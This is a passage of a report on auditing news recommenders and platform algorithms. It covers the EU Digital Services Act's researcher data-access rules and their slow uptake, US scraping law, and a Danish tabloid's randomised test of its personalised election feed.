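Before signing a contract, a newspaper could require a description of the training data and the people who labelled it, error rates for named groups, a version number with every output, and notice before the model changes. It also needs permission to test the system and publish the results. According to Sharma, the Financial Times's internal checklist for AI products covers whether the training data is representative, whether the team has tested for fairness across demographic groups, and whether staff can switch the model off if something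 goes wrong.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, pay for independent audits and assess "systemic risks", including harm to elections and fundamental rights. These rules, the DSA's strictest, apply to services that the European Commission designates because at least 10% of the EU's population uses them each month. The Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Companies on the list must also offer at least one recommender that doesn't use profiles of their users, which gives auditors a second feed for comparison, as Twitter's chronological feed did.

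The companies publish risk assessments and audit reports each year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their publication has built a searchable library of them. An outsider can use the reports to learn what a company regards as a risk, but needs other data to check whether the company is right.

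Article 40 of the act lets researchers request two kinds of data. To get public data, such as posts anyone can see, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal information and study systemic risks, according to the European Commission (2025). To get non-public data, they must also belong to a research institution and get approval from a national regulator. A newspaper that wanted a platform's internal ranking records would therefore need a university partner.

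That second route has produced very little so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026. They had approved none by mid-September, according to a lecture by the internet researcher Katrin Weller, summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Each platform requires a separate application, and platforms disagree about which data count as public. Researchers have asked for records of the randomised tests that platforms constantly run on new features. These records would be especially valuable because they could show how a ranking change affected real users.

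*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the early failures. The team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, to study paid political content after Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February because it failed five of seven criteria. The applicants worked full time at universities, but they hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the regulator. They now advise others to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

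Goanta and Iamnitchi defend strict safeguards, which seem reasonable when platforms are handing over private records. But a process that takes months and requires a team of lawyers will favour rich universities, and researchers can't use it to examine an election campaign while it is happening.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It has fined X €120 million for breaking the transparency rules, and the American government is joining Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the penalty, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for giving researchers access to data and gave it six months, until January 2027, to carry the plan out, as reported in Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). The access rules cover only the designated services,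 so they don't help someone who wants to audit a newspaper's own tagger or recommender.

The United States has no equivalent national right. Auditors there relied heavily on tools that companies offered voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how they lost two of the most useful ones. Twitter ended free access to its data for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, which tracked popular posts, in 2024.

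The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would fill part of the gap. It would require platforms to support research proposals that the National Science Foundation approves, and would protect researchers from lawsuits if they collect public data responsibly, according to Senator Chris Coons's office in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists the bill as in committee.

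Without that protection, the legal risk of scraping in America is hard to estimate. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the main anti-hacking law probably doesn't forbid copying data from a public website against its owner's wishes (Crocker, 2022, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn’t a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*). The ruling is less helpful for sock-puppet audits, whose accounts usually have to log in, and it doesn't stop a company from suing over its terms of service. X sued two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. Judges of the same court seemed to doubt X's case at a hearing in September 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. A weak case can still deter a small newsroom, which has to pay its lawyers even if it wins.

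### A newspaper's test of its own feed

The Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet tested its personalised feed during the 2022 election. In *Algorithmic agenda-setting*, Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg (2024) compared 63,721 readers who got personalised recommendations with 16,051 who did not. They examined how much political news each group saw and which politicians and issues that news featured.

The experiment could detect the small shifts towards right-wing content and away from hard news because it was so large. If each reader gave a single yes-or-no result, and about half were yes, groups this large would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Even a very small difference can therefore be statistically significant in such a test, and editors still have to decide whether it matters. The researchers also found that re-ranking the stories did not directly cause all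 of the effects, so correcting the ranking formula might not remove them all.

The test's cost is hard to find. Ekstra Bladet had resources that most newspapers lack: close to a million daily users, its own technical staff, and a project with Danish universities funded by Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body, according to Kruse and colleagues. About a fifth of the readers in the experiment received no personalised recommendations, which a publisher may count as lost clicks.

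The clearest consequence of the election test was a warning from Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the newspaper's publisher. He told Sharma that media outlets "must keep an eye on what comes out of algorithms" or risk an editorial result quite different from the one they intended. It is unclear whether the test prompted the publisher to release click data and run its recommender contest later.

Few newspapers have published anything comparable. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), which reports a randomised test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, notes that published results from such tests are scarce and that papers from large platforms often give them only a paragraph or two. An earlier exception, *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020), compared a Dutch business newspaper's recommender with lists its editors had chosen. The recommender gave readers a wider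 range of topics than the editors did, whereas Ekstra Bladet's personalisation narrowed the range. A newspaper therefore can't assume that another's result applies to its own readers.

These tests covered topics, politics and reading habits. Audits in which a newspaper publishes its own tagger's or recommender's errors by race are even harder to find. Publishers have reasons to keep such results private, or not to measure the errors at all, because a four-point gap between racial groups could become a headline or evidence in a lawsuit.
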